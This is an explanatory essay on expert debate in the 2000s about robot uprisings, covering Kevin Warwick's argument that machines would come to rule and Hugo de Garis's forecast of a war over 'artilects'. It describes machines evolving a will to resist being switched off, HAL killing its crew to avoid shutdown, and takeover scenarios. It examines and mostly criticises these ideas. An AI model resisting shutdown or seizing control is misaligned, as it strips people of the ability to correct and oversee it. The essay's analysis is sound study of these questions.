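# Expert Opinion on Robot Uprisings in the 2000s

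## What a robot uprising would be, and what robots could do in the 2000s

A robot uprising is a revolt in which machines deliberately act together against the people who make or own them. The idea comes mainly from fiction, but in the late 1990s and the 2000s a handful of researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) argued in public about whether something like it could happen. Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) at the University of Reading in England, expected machines to surpass human intelligence and end up in charge. Hugo de Garis expected the prospect of such machines to start a war. He designed electronic neural networks that he called artificial brains, first at a laboratory in Japan and later at universities in the United States and China. Rodney Brooks and Jordan Pollack both thought the fear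 was misplaced. Brooks had co-founded the robot maker iRobot and directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the largest of its kind in the world according to MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002). Pollack, a professor of computer science at Brandeis University near Boston, used simulated evolution to design robots.

### What counts as an uprising

The definition of a robot uprising has four parts. The machines must have aims of their own, meaning they pursue an outcome that no person asked for. Those aims must conflict with the aims of the machines' makers or owners. The machines must act on their own aims, and several machines must share an aim and coordinate their actions. A strict definition is useful because an event that lacks one of these parts may still kill people, but it has a different cause and calls for a different remedy.

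Much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomy", which in robotics means a machine's capacity to choose its actions without a person directing each one. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper on armed ground robots by the US Army officer Lisa Shay (2010), sorts robots by who or what controls their moving parts. A person controls a tele-operated robot, using sensor data sent over a communications link, while an onboard computer controls an autonomous robot without human help. A semi-autonomous robot combines the two. For example, an operator can drive the robot, but the computer cuts the motor when it comes within four inches of a wall and prevents the operator from moving it closer. Autonomy in this sense does not require the machine to want anything. The robot that stops at walls is following a rule that somebody wrote, and one that crosses a whole building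 unaided may only be following more rules of the same kind.

Several other kinds of event can resemble an uprising. The most common is malfunction, in which a worn part or a coding error causes a machine to injure someone. The machine has moved against its owner's wishes, but it has no aim of its own. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the machine as a weapon, as when a soldier steers an armed robot into the wrong house or a criminal breaks into its controls.

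Machines can also displace people without violence. UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004) reported that, relative to the cost of human labour, robot prices had fallen from an index of 100 in 1990 to 15 in Germany and 12 in North America, and that the newer robots were much better. Employers, not the robots, decided to automate in response to these changes.

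Takeover is the hardest of these terms to keep separate from an uprising. In a takeover, machines gain decisive power over people, whether or not they are hostile. An uprising would be one route to this. Another would be a machine that has no ill will but pursues a harmless-sounding task too literally and cannot be stopped. Alphr's *Reality check* recounts an example from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a robot told to make people happy concludes that putting electrodes in their faces is the most efficient way to produce smiles.

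Finally, people might fight one another over whether to build powerful machines at all. Both sides would be human, and the war could happen before the machines existed. De Garis is a leading name in the debate about robot uprisings, but he mainly predicted this kind of war.

### Where the picture of revolt came from

Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*, 1920) introduced both the word "robot", from *robota*, meaning forced labour, and the story of the robots' revolt. In the play, a company mass-produces artificial workers, made of synthetic flesh rather than metal, and sells them around the world. One of its scientists secretly alters some of them to make them more like people. The robots then organise and kill almost all of humanity, but do not know how to make more robots. The revolt meets all four parts of the definition. Čapek also explains the first part, as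 the robots have aims because the scientist gave them something close to human feelings.

Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, took a different approach in the stories he began publishing around 1940. His robots have three built-in laws, ranked by priority. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. The plots are mostly about strange consequences of the laws, with little open revolt. Shay reported a consensus that the laws were a convenient fictional device, though readers sometimes take them for an engineering proposal. She compared them with the US Army's rules for soldiers, which require them to fight only enemy combatants and to treat civilians humanely. A robot could not have followed those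 rules in 2010, because no robot control system could work out who counted as an enemy combatant.

Films shaped the image of a robot uprising more than books did. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills most of the crew after concluding that their plan to switch it off endangers the mission. HAL has an aim and acts against the crew, but it acts alone, so the film lacks one element of an uprising. *The Terminator* (1984) has every element, with a military computer network that turns on humanity and fights it with robot soldiers. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won. *I, Robot* (2004) takes its title and its laws of robotics from Asimov, but its robots revolt despite those laws.

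In the 2000s, writers on robots routinely mentioned the Terminator, and reporters repeatedly described ordinary accidents in the vocabulary of the films. Shay told fellow officers that film robots, friendly or murderous, "bear no resemblance" to the ones the military used.

### Three reported rebellions

Gaak was a robot about two feet tall, one of twelve in an experiment at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, in the north of England. Visitors watched the robots learn as they competed, some searching for food and others, including Gaak, hunting them as predators. In June 2002 Noel Sharkey, a professor working on the experiment, left Gaak unattended for 15 minutes in a small makeshift pen outside the arena. Higgens reported in *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (2002) that it forced its way out of the pen, went down an access slope and through the front door, and reached the entrance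 to the car park, where a visitor nearly drove over it. In a later account, Oxford Politics Blog's *Escape of the Gaak*, the robot reached the M1 motorway, but Higgens's account is more likely to be right because it was written the day after the event.

Higgens called this a "bid for freedom", and a post on the technology site Slashdot, *"Living robot" Escapes Lab, Makes It To...Parking Lot* (2002), asked whether the T-1000, the shape-changing killer of the second Terminator film, would soon follow. Sharkey said the robots were "perfectly harmless and won't be taking over just yet". This is the only one of the three cases in which the machine showed autonomy by choosing its own route, and Sharkey admitted that its ability to find its way out had surprised everyone. But nobody showed that Gaak was seeking anything outside. A robot that has learned to roam an arena in search of prey will probably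 keep roaming when somebody puts it down elsewhere, and a weak fence and an open door can explain the rest. Gaak also acted alone and opposed nobody. The Oxford blog fairly concluded that learning machines are unpredictable, but unpredictable behaviour is very different from hostile behaviour.

The second case was far worse. On 12 October 2007, during a training exercise at Lohatla in South Africa's Northern Cape, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired into the soldiers beside it, killing nine and injuring 15. The first reports made the gun seem to act on its own. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a "wildly swinging computerised" weapon that sprayed hundreds of shells and emptied both its magazines. A week later, The Register asked in the second headline of *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) whether a software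 glitch was to blame for the "berserker".

Official accounts described a short burst of fire, nothing like hundreds of rounds. Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, told parliament that technicians had only just finished repairing the gun, one of eight standing 20 metres apart in a line. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) put the length of the burst at an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) cited the same minister as saying that the gun swung 90 degrees to the left and fired eight shells in two seconds. In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of that type, Semono reported in *Lekota* (2008). A similar pin had failed in another country, and the manufacturer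 had not shared this information.

The board and the police ruled out both software and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht interviewed, disputed the second finding. He thought the crew had been working without end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. Whether or not anyone was negligent, the dispute is about mechanical parts such as pins and stops. The Lohatla gun had no goal of its own, and it met no other part of the definition of a robot uprising.

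The third story came from Iraq and has the most complicated record. SWORDS was a small tracked robot, of the type armies use for bomb disposal, with a light machine gun mounted on top. A soldier drove it and fired the gun from a remote terminal. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* reported that in early 2005 the US Army was preparing to send 18 of them to the war within months. Three arrived, in the summer of 2007. The Army had approved 80 more, but *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) reported that a lack of money was holding them up.

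In April 2008 the American magazine *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled the three robots off the battlefield almost at once. It cited Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, who had said that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". Within days, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described the robot as apparently trying to aim at the soldiers around it, under a line about a "kill-droid rebellion". Fahey had described only a movement, and the retelling added the attempt to aim, which implies intention.

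Fahey later told Danger Room that SWORDS was still deployed (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008), and a spokesperson for Foster-Miller, the manufacturer, called the story an urban legend. She said the robot had made three uncommanded movements, all before it passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. The third happened after testers left the robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. The motor began to overheat and shut off, and the robot slid back down the hill.

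Her account differs slightly from Fahey's. Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that he heard Fahey say at a conference that the turret had moved without a command and that the gun had never fired by itself, but that "everybody lost confidence in it" anyway. Fahey blamed a rushed development programme. It is still unclear when the turret moved, but it is well documented that the Army kept the robots in Iraq in fixed positions behind sandbags, which led one of the manufacturer's executives to ask "why not just put it on a tripod". An Army statement that Shay reproduces adds that troops had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty and had not fired the guns in combat. SWORDS had faults that gave people good reason to be nervous, but it had no aims and almost no autonomy.

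### The machines of the decade

Most robots of the 2000s were factory arms, bolted to the floor and repeating a programmed path as they welded, painted or lifted. IndustryWeek's *Robots Thrive In Industry As Labor Costs Grow* (2004) counted 800,772 robots at work in industry at the end of 2003. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2009* (2009) put the figure at the end of 2008 between 1,036,000 and 1,300,000, depending on whether an average robot is assumed to last 12 years or 15. Car factories in Japan, Germany and Italy had about one robot for every ten workers. A factory arm is autonomous in the limited sense that no operator guides each movement, but the simplest kind would repeat its welding motions even if the car body were missing.

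The number of household robots grew much faster. *World Robotics 2003*, an earlier edition of the same annual survey, counted a little over 50,000 robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers at the end of 2002 and predicted a tenfold rise by the end of 2006. The next edition counted about 610,000 at the end of 2003, so the total had passed the predicted level three years early. By May 2005 the most popular model, iRobot's Roomba, had sold 1.2 million units, according to a newspaper article quoted in Robotic Nation's *Where are the robots?* (2005). In 2008, people around the world bought about 940,000 robot vacuum cleaners.

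Robot vacuum cleaners were the first self-directing mobile machines that ordinary people met in large numbers. They decided for themselves when to turn and where to go next, but did so rather badly. Brooks, whose company was about to start selling them, told MIT Technology Review in 2002 that cleaning robots could estimate their position indoors, though less well than a person. He said robots could not do this outdoors, on uneven ground without reliable landmarks. Joseph Engelberger, who had brought the first industrial robots to market decades earlier, told a conference in 2005 that he was surprised and disappointed at how little had reached the home. He wanted a robot that could look after old people.

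The walking humanoids came closest to the robots of the films, but for most of the decade they depended on people out of the audience's sight. Honda's ASIMO, which appeared in 2000, stood 120 cm tall, weighed 43 kg and walked at up to 1.6 km/h. Honda listed as one of its improvements that a person could control its walking and gestures from a workstation or a portable controller. The 2005 model was 10 cm taller and could run at 6 km/h, with both feet off the ground for 0.08 seconds at a time. ASIMO also gained some independence in narrow tasks. The Engineer's *Stepping up a gear* describes a version that lined itself up with markers before climbing stairs and used sensors in its wrists to judge how hard to push a trolley. Honda did not announce an ASIMO that could keep moving without an operator's control until 2011, and it presented this as a world first (Honda, 2011). Even that model could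 walk for only 40 minutes before it needed to recharge, according to Honda's *About ASIMO*.

Military robots had even less independence. iRobot's PackBot, small enough for a soldier to carry, was still in late development when it was sent to search for survivors in the ruins of the World Trade Center in September 2001. By the end of the decade the US military had sent at least 6,000 ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Shay, most of them for scouting or bomb disposal. The two popular models, the PackBot and the Talon, weighed between 50 and 100 pounds and moved at up to six miles an hour. Each robot needed its own soldier to operate it from nearby. Shay explained that if the operator were on another continent, the video would take about a quarter of a second to arrive by satellite and the command would take another quarter of a second to get back. In that time a robot moving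 at a slow walking pace of three feet per second would cover 18 inches, far enough to hit a bomb around the corner. Concrete and steel also weakened the radio signal, so in a town the operator had to be within a few dozen yards.

This matters for the last part of the definition. Each bomb-disposal robot in 2008 needed its own operator and control unit, and any coordination among the robots went through their operators.

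Some machines of the time did work entirely alone. iRobot had spent three years testing a robot that crawled down oil wells, where no radio signal could reach it and a cable was impractical. If it got into trouble, it had to rearrange itself and climb back to the surface without help. Brooks rated its autonomy and intelligence above those of Sojourner, the rover that NASA had landed on Mars in 1997, which could receive instructions from Earth. The first version of the oil-well robot only collected data on flow, pressure and water levels. It is a clear example of a machine with a good deal of autonomy but no aims of its own, since it went down the well because an oil company wanted the data.

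Brooks thought that poor perception held the rest back. Machines in 2002 could detect motion, follow a moving object and pick out a face. No vision system could tell a mobile phone on a table from a small clock or a piece of sushi, and Brooks doubted that anyone had any idea how to build one that could. (Neural networks trained on very large collections of labelled photographs removed most of that obstacle in the 2010s.) When he walked into his own office and told the computer to turn on the lights, nothing happened until he repeated the command slowly into a small microphone on the table.

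People who worked with such machines every day found talk of revolt hard to take seriously. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who studies future risks, said years later that if your robot keeps failing to cross a room, "it's hard to imagine a robot uprising". The Alphr article that quotes him makes clear that he meant this as a warning about overconfidence. He compared the roboticists with synthetic biologists who expect their field to change the world but consider their organisms perfectly safe because the ones they have made so far have been safe.

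## Kevin Warwick's argument that machines would come to rule

Kevin Warwick worked with robots no more capable than these and came to the opposite conclusion. He set it out in *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, a popular book published in March 1997. An American university press reissued it in 2004 with the subtitle *The Breakthrough in Artificial Intelligence*. Andrew (1999) reviewed a revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, under the same title and pointed out that Warwick used "robot" and "machine" interchangeably and meant both to cover computer networks, such as those that trade on the stock market. In the worst case Warwick imagined, machines would exploit people as people have exploited farm animals, and might even hunt them for sport.

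### The four premises

The book is chatty and informal, but its argument comes down to four premises:

1. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
2. The more intelligent party dominates the less intelligent one.
3. Commercial and military competition will keep people from halting the development of such machines, or from switching them off.
4. Among machines that can modify themselves, those that change in the direction of a "will to survive" are more likely to resist being switched off.

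Warwick was surest that machines would become more intelligent. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article published the day after the book, he called this certain, and he expected machines to reach the human level before very long. One of his reasons was that a machine can expand almost without limit, while a brain has little room to grow. Machines were already ahead in arithmetic, memory and speed, and they could sense ultraviolet light and X-rays, which people cannot. But machines could keep improving without overtaking people at everything that matters, and a lead in arithmetic is weak evidence that they will.

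Warwick based his second premise on a comparison with animals and stated it as fact. He argued that many animals are stronger or faster than people, so people must owe their dominance to intelligence, and anything more intelligent would dominate people in turn.

He supported the third premise with an economic argument, that firms automate when it is profitable, and a military example. He imagined a defence network that answers an attack by launching missiles or pilotless aircraft without human involvement. If the enemy had such a network too, an intelligent one might decide to fire first. Neither country could safely switch off its network, because that would leave it exposed. Warwick thought nobody could switch off the Internet either, because it was too big and people depended on it too much. His confidence varied even within this example, as he wrote that the network "might" fire first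 but that people "will" eventually lose control of the Internet.

Warwick presented the fourth premise only as a likelihood. The mechanism is a kind of natural selection. Suppose that machines can alter their own programs and make copies of themselves, and that people switch some of them off. Any machine that has happened to change in a way that makes it harder to switch off will stay on and go on copying itself. After many rounds such machines will be common, although nobody designed them that way. (Other writers have reached a similar result without any selection, because a machine that is off cannot finish its task.)

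Warwick's argument is weakest on the question of who selects the machines. As long as people decide which machines to copy, they will favour the obedient ones, as farmers have bred docile cattle. Warwick's kind of selection begins only when machines copy themselves without permission, and by then people have lost much of their control. Andrew's summary of the book lists sophisticated autonomous weapons, with the cruise missile as the best-known example, among the machines likely to have a built-in concern for self-preservation. The cruise missile fits this description poorly, since it protects itself only until it reaches its target, where it is meant to explode.

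Without the fourth premise, the will to survive, a takeover could still follow from the other three, because people might come to depend on machines that they no longer dared to stop. This would not be an uprising, since no machine would need an aim of its own. Warwick needs the fourth premise to conclude that machines would fight back, and he stated it more cautiously than the others.

### The Seven Dwarfs

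Warwick's evidence that this process had begun was a group of small wheeled robots in his laboratory, known as the Seven Dwarfs. Their ultrasonic sensors measured distance from the echo of a sound. Andrew reported that Warwick's department had built several generations of them. The robots could avoid obstacles, look for a recharging station and improve with practice, and later versions could exchange simple signals.

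In September 1995 Warwick told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that a computer able to match some human thinking would exist within 50 years, according to Connor (1995) in *Machines 'could take over planet'*. He said a new form of life that could out-think people might begin to take over by the end of the 21st century. At this point he called this a possibility, and said it would be crazy to rule it out. He added that people could not count on intelligent robots to be generous, because people are not generous to less intelligent animals. A year later Roland Burns of the University of Plymouth told the same association that society was moving "inevitably" towards a world run by intelligent machines, according to The Independent.

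Tech Monitor, relying on the Daily Telegraph, reported a much bolder statement by Warwick to the association, that robots could be as intelligent as people within 15 years and could decide to destroy the human race soon afterwards. The item is undated, and its timetable is so different from Connor's that it may describe another year's meeting. Warwick cited the behaviour of the seven robots as support. In one mode they drove about at random, but all moved away if a person came towards them. They could also travel in file like ducks. Warwick said that each had its own character, that some were "pretty obnoxious", and that nobody could predict what they would do next.

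Simple rules can produce this behaviour. A robot that turns away from whatever its sensors detect coming closer will seem to flee, and robots will form a line if each keeps a set distance behind the one in front. Small differences in their motors, sensors or past learning could account for the seven characters, but neither these differences nor the rules bring a robot closer to making decisions about humanity.

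Warwick's best-known result with these robots came in 1998, when one of them learned to move around a pen in Reading without hitting the walls. What it had learned then went over the Internet to a second robot in Buffalo, New York, which began to move in the same way. The *Guinness Book of Records* listed this as a first, though Warwick laughingly told Salon (*Professor cyborg*, 1999) that he had no idea why. He called it "a fairly simple demonstration that robots do learn and adapt", and said the critical point was that robots do not just do what people program them to do. He went on to describe robots that would reprogram and rebuild themselves and create their own languages. The publisher of the reissued *March of the Machines* (2004) advertised robots that already communicated in their own language and taught one another.

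The experiment supports the first half of this. The robot worked out how to avoid the walls without a programmer specifying its movements. But the researchers chose that task, and they built the link to Buffalo. The second robot received a useful skill from the first, but neither gained an aim. Warwick's conclusion requires robots that choose their own goals, and the experiment showed only that robots can work out how to achieve a goal someone else has chosen. Andrew noted that the book acknowledges an enormous gap between the Dwarfs and machines that might challenge people. He still thought the work worthwhile, because a physical robot has to deal with all the irregularities that a programmer can leave out of a simulation.

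Another of the Reading robots gives a better reason to worry. Rogerr, a waist-high metal dome on wheels, was supposed to follow Warwick round a half-marathon by keeping a constant distance from an infrared transmitter at his waist. Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*, reported that when the race began Rogerr set off in the opposite direction and fell over a kerb, because infrared rays from the sun had confused it. In Warwick's own account two decades later, the robot followed him for a while before it turned towards the sun. In both versions, as Warwick himself recognised, the robot did what its designers had told it to do rather than what they wanted. A more powerful machine could do serious damage in the same way, but Rogerr went wrong without having a will of its own.

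### What the reviewers disputed

John Durant, a specialist in the public understanding of science, reviewed the book for the *New Statesman* in April 1997 and pointed out that Warwick had ascribed motives to a chess computer. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but lost the match. Warwick wrote that it had "let Kasparov win" after showing him who was the better player. Deep Blue searched possible moves for the strongest one. It had no representation of what Kasparov thought of it and no reason to care, so it could not have lost on purpose out of something like courtesy. If Warwick could see a motive there, his reports of character and obnoxiousness in the Dwarfs are weak evidence that the robots had either.

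Durant complained that the book contained a good deal of this, and that he could not tell how seriously Warwick meant it. Warwick partly conceded the point in The Engineer's *Cyborg pioneer Professor Kevin Warwick*, saying that being "a little bit confrontational" was an important way to get people arguing in the pub. That may well be true, but the approach leaves readers unsure which of his claims he would defend.

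Durant also objected to the idea that computers threaten people at all. He held that the computers of the day were expressions of human power, because people use machines and not the other way round. Warwick gave a partial answer in 1999, when he told Salon that some computer scientists had "their head in the sand" and that their belief that people could always determine what a machine would do was "a complete load of rubbish". He was right that learning machines surprise their makers, as Rogerr and the escaped robot Gaak had done, but a machine can be unpredictable and still have no power over anyone. His third premise gives him a better reply, because a bank that cannot open without its computers is still using them but can no longer do without them. Durant and Warwick could both be right, since Durant was describing the machines of 1997 and Warwick was describing a dependence that he expected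 to grow.

The most damaging criticism came from the physicist Don Braben, who reviewed the book in *New Scientist* in May 1997 and complained that Warwick never made clear what he meant by intelligence, although everything depended on it. Andrew noticed that through most of the book Warwick equated intelligence with the power to dominate. On that meaning the second premise is true by definition, since whoever has more power to dominate will dominate. But the first premise becomes very hard to support, because a machine that is good at chess and arithmetic has not shown any power to dominate anybody. If intelligence instead means skill at tasks like these, the first premise looks fairly safe, but the second loses its support, because chess grandmasters do not dominate other people. Warwick needed one meaning that made both premises plausible, and he did not supply it.

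In 2019, Warwick was still treating danger as part of the definition of intelligence, saying that a machine that caused people no problems could not really be intelligent.

A passage in Warwick's 1997 article also counts against the second premise. He imagined a human born with 1,000 times the normal brain power, and thought that everyone else could drop this person into the Thames one night and sleep soundly. So he did not believe that intelligence is enough to win control. The superhuman loses because the rest of humanity is already organised and in charge. Machines would need a better position, and in Warwick's account they have one because people will have put them in charge of weapons, banks and trade. His argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise and very little on how clever the machines are.

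Andrew was broadly sympathetic to the book, but he thought Warwick had made the wrong comparison, between a network of machines, which can keep growing, and a brain, which cannot. In a real conflict, a breakaway group of machines would face human brains together with all the machines still under human control, which Andrew thought made a takeover rather less likely. (V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made a similar point in *Human Physiology* in 2000.) He thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting a deliberate takeover soon. He was more concerned about machines enlisted in human wars, harmful side effects that people play down for short-term benefit, and dependence on reliable systems that turn out to contain a hidden fault. All of these could happen under a modest reading of the first three premises, even if machines had no desires.

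### The forecasts on the cover

On the cover of the 1997 edition of Warwick's *March of the Machines*, the publisher announced that robots with the brain power of insects already existed, that robots with the brain power of cats would follow within five years, and that robots more intelligent than people would follow in ten to 50 years. According to another blurb for the book, existing robots had the brain power of a wasp, and robots could be as intelligent as people in only ten years. Publishers usually write blurbs, but Warwick made similar forecasts in his own name. In 1999 he told Salon that computer brains at least as powerful as human ones were 20 to 30 years away.

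The cover text forecast a machine with the brain power of a cat by 2002, but none had appeared by then. A cat can recognise its owner, judge a jump and stalk a bird, and the machine vision that Brooks described in 2002 was nowhere near good enough for this. The closest thing at Reading was Hissing Sid, a walking mechanical cat that students had built and named after the noise of its compressed-air legs. No reader of the cover would have taken "brain power" to mean raw computing speed, an interpretation that might have saved the forecast. In late 2005 Warwick was still touring the country to show schoolchildren his robots, including the Seven Dwarfs, according to the University of Reading's *The Ghosts of Christmas Future* (2005). Martin Robbins, writing for *Vice* in 2014, cited the cover text as an example of the extravagant claims that had hurt the reputation of robotics.

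The ten-year forecast for human-level robots failed as well, since even ASIMO still needed an operator in 2007.

The wider forecast gave a range of ten to 50 years from 1997, which is so wide that it cannot be proved wrong until 2047. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, still spoke of machines more intelligent than people as something to come. He feared them for much the same reason as Warwick, and said that humanity would be "toast" unless people made such machines care about them, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026). Warwick was badly wrong about what robots would do within ten years, but he may still be right about the next 40, since a forecast can have the wrong date and the right direction.

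### Joining people to machines

The blurb that mentions the wasp says Warwick wanted an urgent treaty against the proliferation of intelligent machines. This fits badly with his third premise, because the rivalry that is supposed to make a halt impossible would also make such a treaty hard to agree and harder to enforce. He put far more work into another remedy. If machines were going to pull ahead, people should connect themselves to machines and keep up. He had hinted at this in 1995, when he said that people would fall behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". (Brooks also expected people and machines to merge, though he did not think of it as a defence.)

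In August 1998 Warwick's family doctor implanted a glass capsule about 23 mm long in his left arm. It held a radio-frequency identification chip, which gives out an identifying signal when a reader is close by. Sensors in the doorways of his department picked up the signal, and the building opened doors for him, turned on lights, started his computer and greeted him by name. He kept the capsule in for nine days.

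The committee of Britain's largest society of AI researchers objected to the choice of Warwick to give the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a famous series for young people. Writing for the committee in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (2000), Simon Colton pointed out that Warwick's implanted chip had no connection to his nerves and that a badge on his shirt would have had the same effect. Warwick's own later account supports this, since the building could already track people who carried something like a smartcard. Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) reported that Warwick dismissed the complaint with a reply that did not address the badge, saying the lectures were about "exciting kids and people about science".

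Warwick's second, far more ambitious implant let signals pass both ways between his nervous system and a computer. In March 2002 surgeons in Oxford fixed a square of silicon about 3 mm wide, with 100 tiny electrodes, into the main nerve at his left wrist. Wires ran up inside his arm and came out through the skin to electronics that he wore in a gauntlet. He described the results in Archives of IT's *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), an interview for a charity that records the history of computing. Blindfolded, he could tell when an object was approaching because an ultrasonic sensor sent pulses into his nerve more often as the object came nearer. From New York he opened and closed a robot hand in Reading, and he could tell from the returning pulses how hard it was gripping. On 10 June 2002 his doctor put two electrodes into a nerve of his wife, Irena, and Warwick felt a pulse each time she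 closed her hand.

These experiments were achievements, and researchers have since used the same kind of implant to let paralysed people move a cursor or a robot hand. But they fall far short as a defence against machines, because Warwick worried that machines would out-think people, and neither experiment helped him think better. He had gained a crude extra sense, remote control of a hand, and a signal about as informative as a tap on the shoulder.

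Warwick told Salon after the first experiment that a person linked to a computer becomes something different, and that "your values and judgment will change". If so, even with better implants, the beings who kept up with the machines might not care about the things that people wanted to protect. In 2019 he asked whether people who communicated by thought alone would still be human, and left the question open.

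Very few people followed him. Around 2018, in a piece titled *Kevin Warwick*, he told the Polish newspaper Dziennik Gazeta Prawna that he was amazed the idea of the cyborg had not caught on even in its simplest form. He thought he might have run his own experiments too early and tried to do too much at once.

In his interview of 10 June 2019 for Archives of IT, his most recent dated statement on the subject, Warwick said that machines did not yet have human-level intelligence but were clearly heading that way. He described two possible futures. In the good one, people link their brains to computers and to each other. In the bad one, they fail to do so, and AI acts against them in "some sort of terminator scenario" in which they lose control and then their lives. In 1997 he had told readers to be ready for slavery, but by 2019 he presented disaster as one of two possible outcomes. His third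 premise had hardly changed. He said the danger came from a network, rather than a computer in the corner that somebody could turn off, and that in practice nobody could switch off the Internet any more.

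## Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over intelligent machines

Hugo de Garis agreed with Warwick that machines would far surpass people, but he expected people to start the killing. He called a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He forecast a war late in the 21st century between people who want to build artilects and people determined to stop them, with billions killed. He also thought that artilects might exterminate humanity, and he expected fear of this to drive the opponents to fight.

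De Garis set out the forecast in a book-length text, *The Artilect War* (2001), which appeared in print four years later. He later condensed it into an eleven-page paper, also called *The Artilect War* (2008), for the first conference on artificial general intelligence.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis called the builders Cosmists, from "cosmos". They would see human concerns as tiny beside a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and the artilect as the next step in evolution. Building it would be a kind of religion for people who had given up older ones. De Garis also saw two pressures to build artilects that did not depend on anyone's philosophy. Artificial brains would become the world's largest industry, and neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers. This matches Warwick's third premise, that competition will prevent a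 halt.

The Terrans, named after "terra", would put human survival first. They would fear that artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. De Garis did not claim that this would happen. He answered the objection that artilects might respect people as their parents by saying that nobody could be certain of it.

De Garis also found very strong the Terrans' argument that nobody could predict what an artilect would do. A human brain has about a quadrillion connections, far too many to design by hand, so engineers would have to breed artilects through repeated variation and selection, and would not understand the result. Even testing one in a factory might be dangerous. He was partly right. Developers train today's large neural networks instead of wiring them by hand, and still cannot predict much of their behaviour from their inner workings. But if a machine's behaviour is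 unpredictable, nobody can claim that it will probably kill people.

A third group, the Cyborgs, would add artilect components to their own brains, much as Warwick proposed. Some of them would argue that if everyone became an artilect, there would be nothing left to fight about. De Garis called this naive, because it would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate. He imagined a mother who puts a computer the size of a grain of sugar into her newborn's brain. Only about a trillionth of the child's mental capacity would then be human, and in his view she would in effect have killed her baby. Terrans could not tell Cyborgs from other people by sight, so they would become more suspicious and strike sooner, which means that Warwick's way of escaping the machines would bring the war closer. The point about unequal rates is good, but the story of the baby assumes that the added capacity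 would have thoughts of its own instead of serving the child's.

De Garis avoided taking a side for about ten years, until friends accused him of hypocrisy for asking everyone else to choose. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," he then wrote, though he called himself a Terran in public because he wanted people to have the chance to stop the Cosmists. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, De Garis (2001) said of his own position, "I'm both". Yet in that essay he took the Cosmist position, with a warning, when he ranked human extinction as a lesser tragedy than never building artilects, one of which he said would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He did not think work on artificial brains should stop yet, since for about 30 years they would be too useful to suppress.

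### How the war would begin

In the book, people at first treat talking machines as amusing toys and joke about their limitations, but each year's models understand more, and owners begin to ask how intelligent the makers will let them become. Then something goes wrong, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners' drinks or a network of weapons escaping control. The public demands a ban on any further increase in machine intelligence, and eventually almost every country adopts one. The Cosmists start working in secret. A few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, posing as a mining company or a religious order, and develop both artilects and weapons. When the Terrans find out, each side threatens to destroy the other.

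De Garis's 2008 paper ends differently. The Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs, who have anticipated the attack and strike back. In both versions, the Terrans have to act before artilects exist because they would lose afterwards, and the Cosmists arm themselves because they know this.

The scale of the war in de Garis's forecast depends on the details, although he called the later steps speculation and said the details hardly mattered because most routes led to a major war. Once nearly every government has turned Terran, police could deal with a few hundred people on an asteroid, unless those people had weapons that could kill billions. De Garis gave them such weapons, including self-copying molecular machines that eat all the plants.

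The forecast also depends on slow progress. Many of his colleagues expected that a machine of human intelligence would quickly redesign itself and far surpass people. De Garis thought that scientists would need decades to work out how the brain functions, piece by piece, which would leave time for opposing parties to form and grow hostile. He admitted that he might be wrong. If artilects could escape human control within seconds, he wrote, the whole debate would become "irrelevant", and there would be no time for the war he predicted.

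IEET's *Transhumanism's Dark Side* describes a peaceful settlement imagined by Giulio Prisco, a writer sympathetic to the Cosmists. The Cosmists would leave for the stars and keep an embassy for any Terrans who wanted to join them. De Garis had already offered a reply for the Terrans, that artilects built far away could still come back. That reply fits Terran fears, but it does not show that Terrans would respond to a distant risk by choosing a war that might kill billions.

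His main evidence that people would divide bitterly came from his own lectures, where he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are an unusual sample, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis expected most of the public to side with the Terrans when the choice became real.

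### A brain against an asteroid

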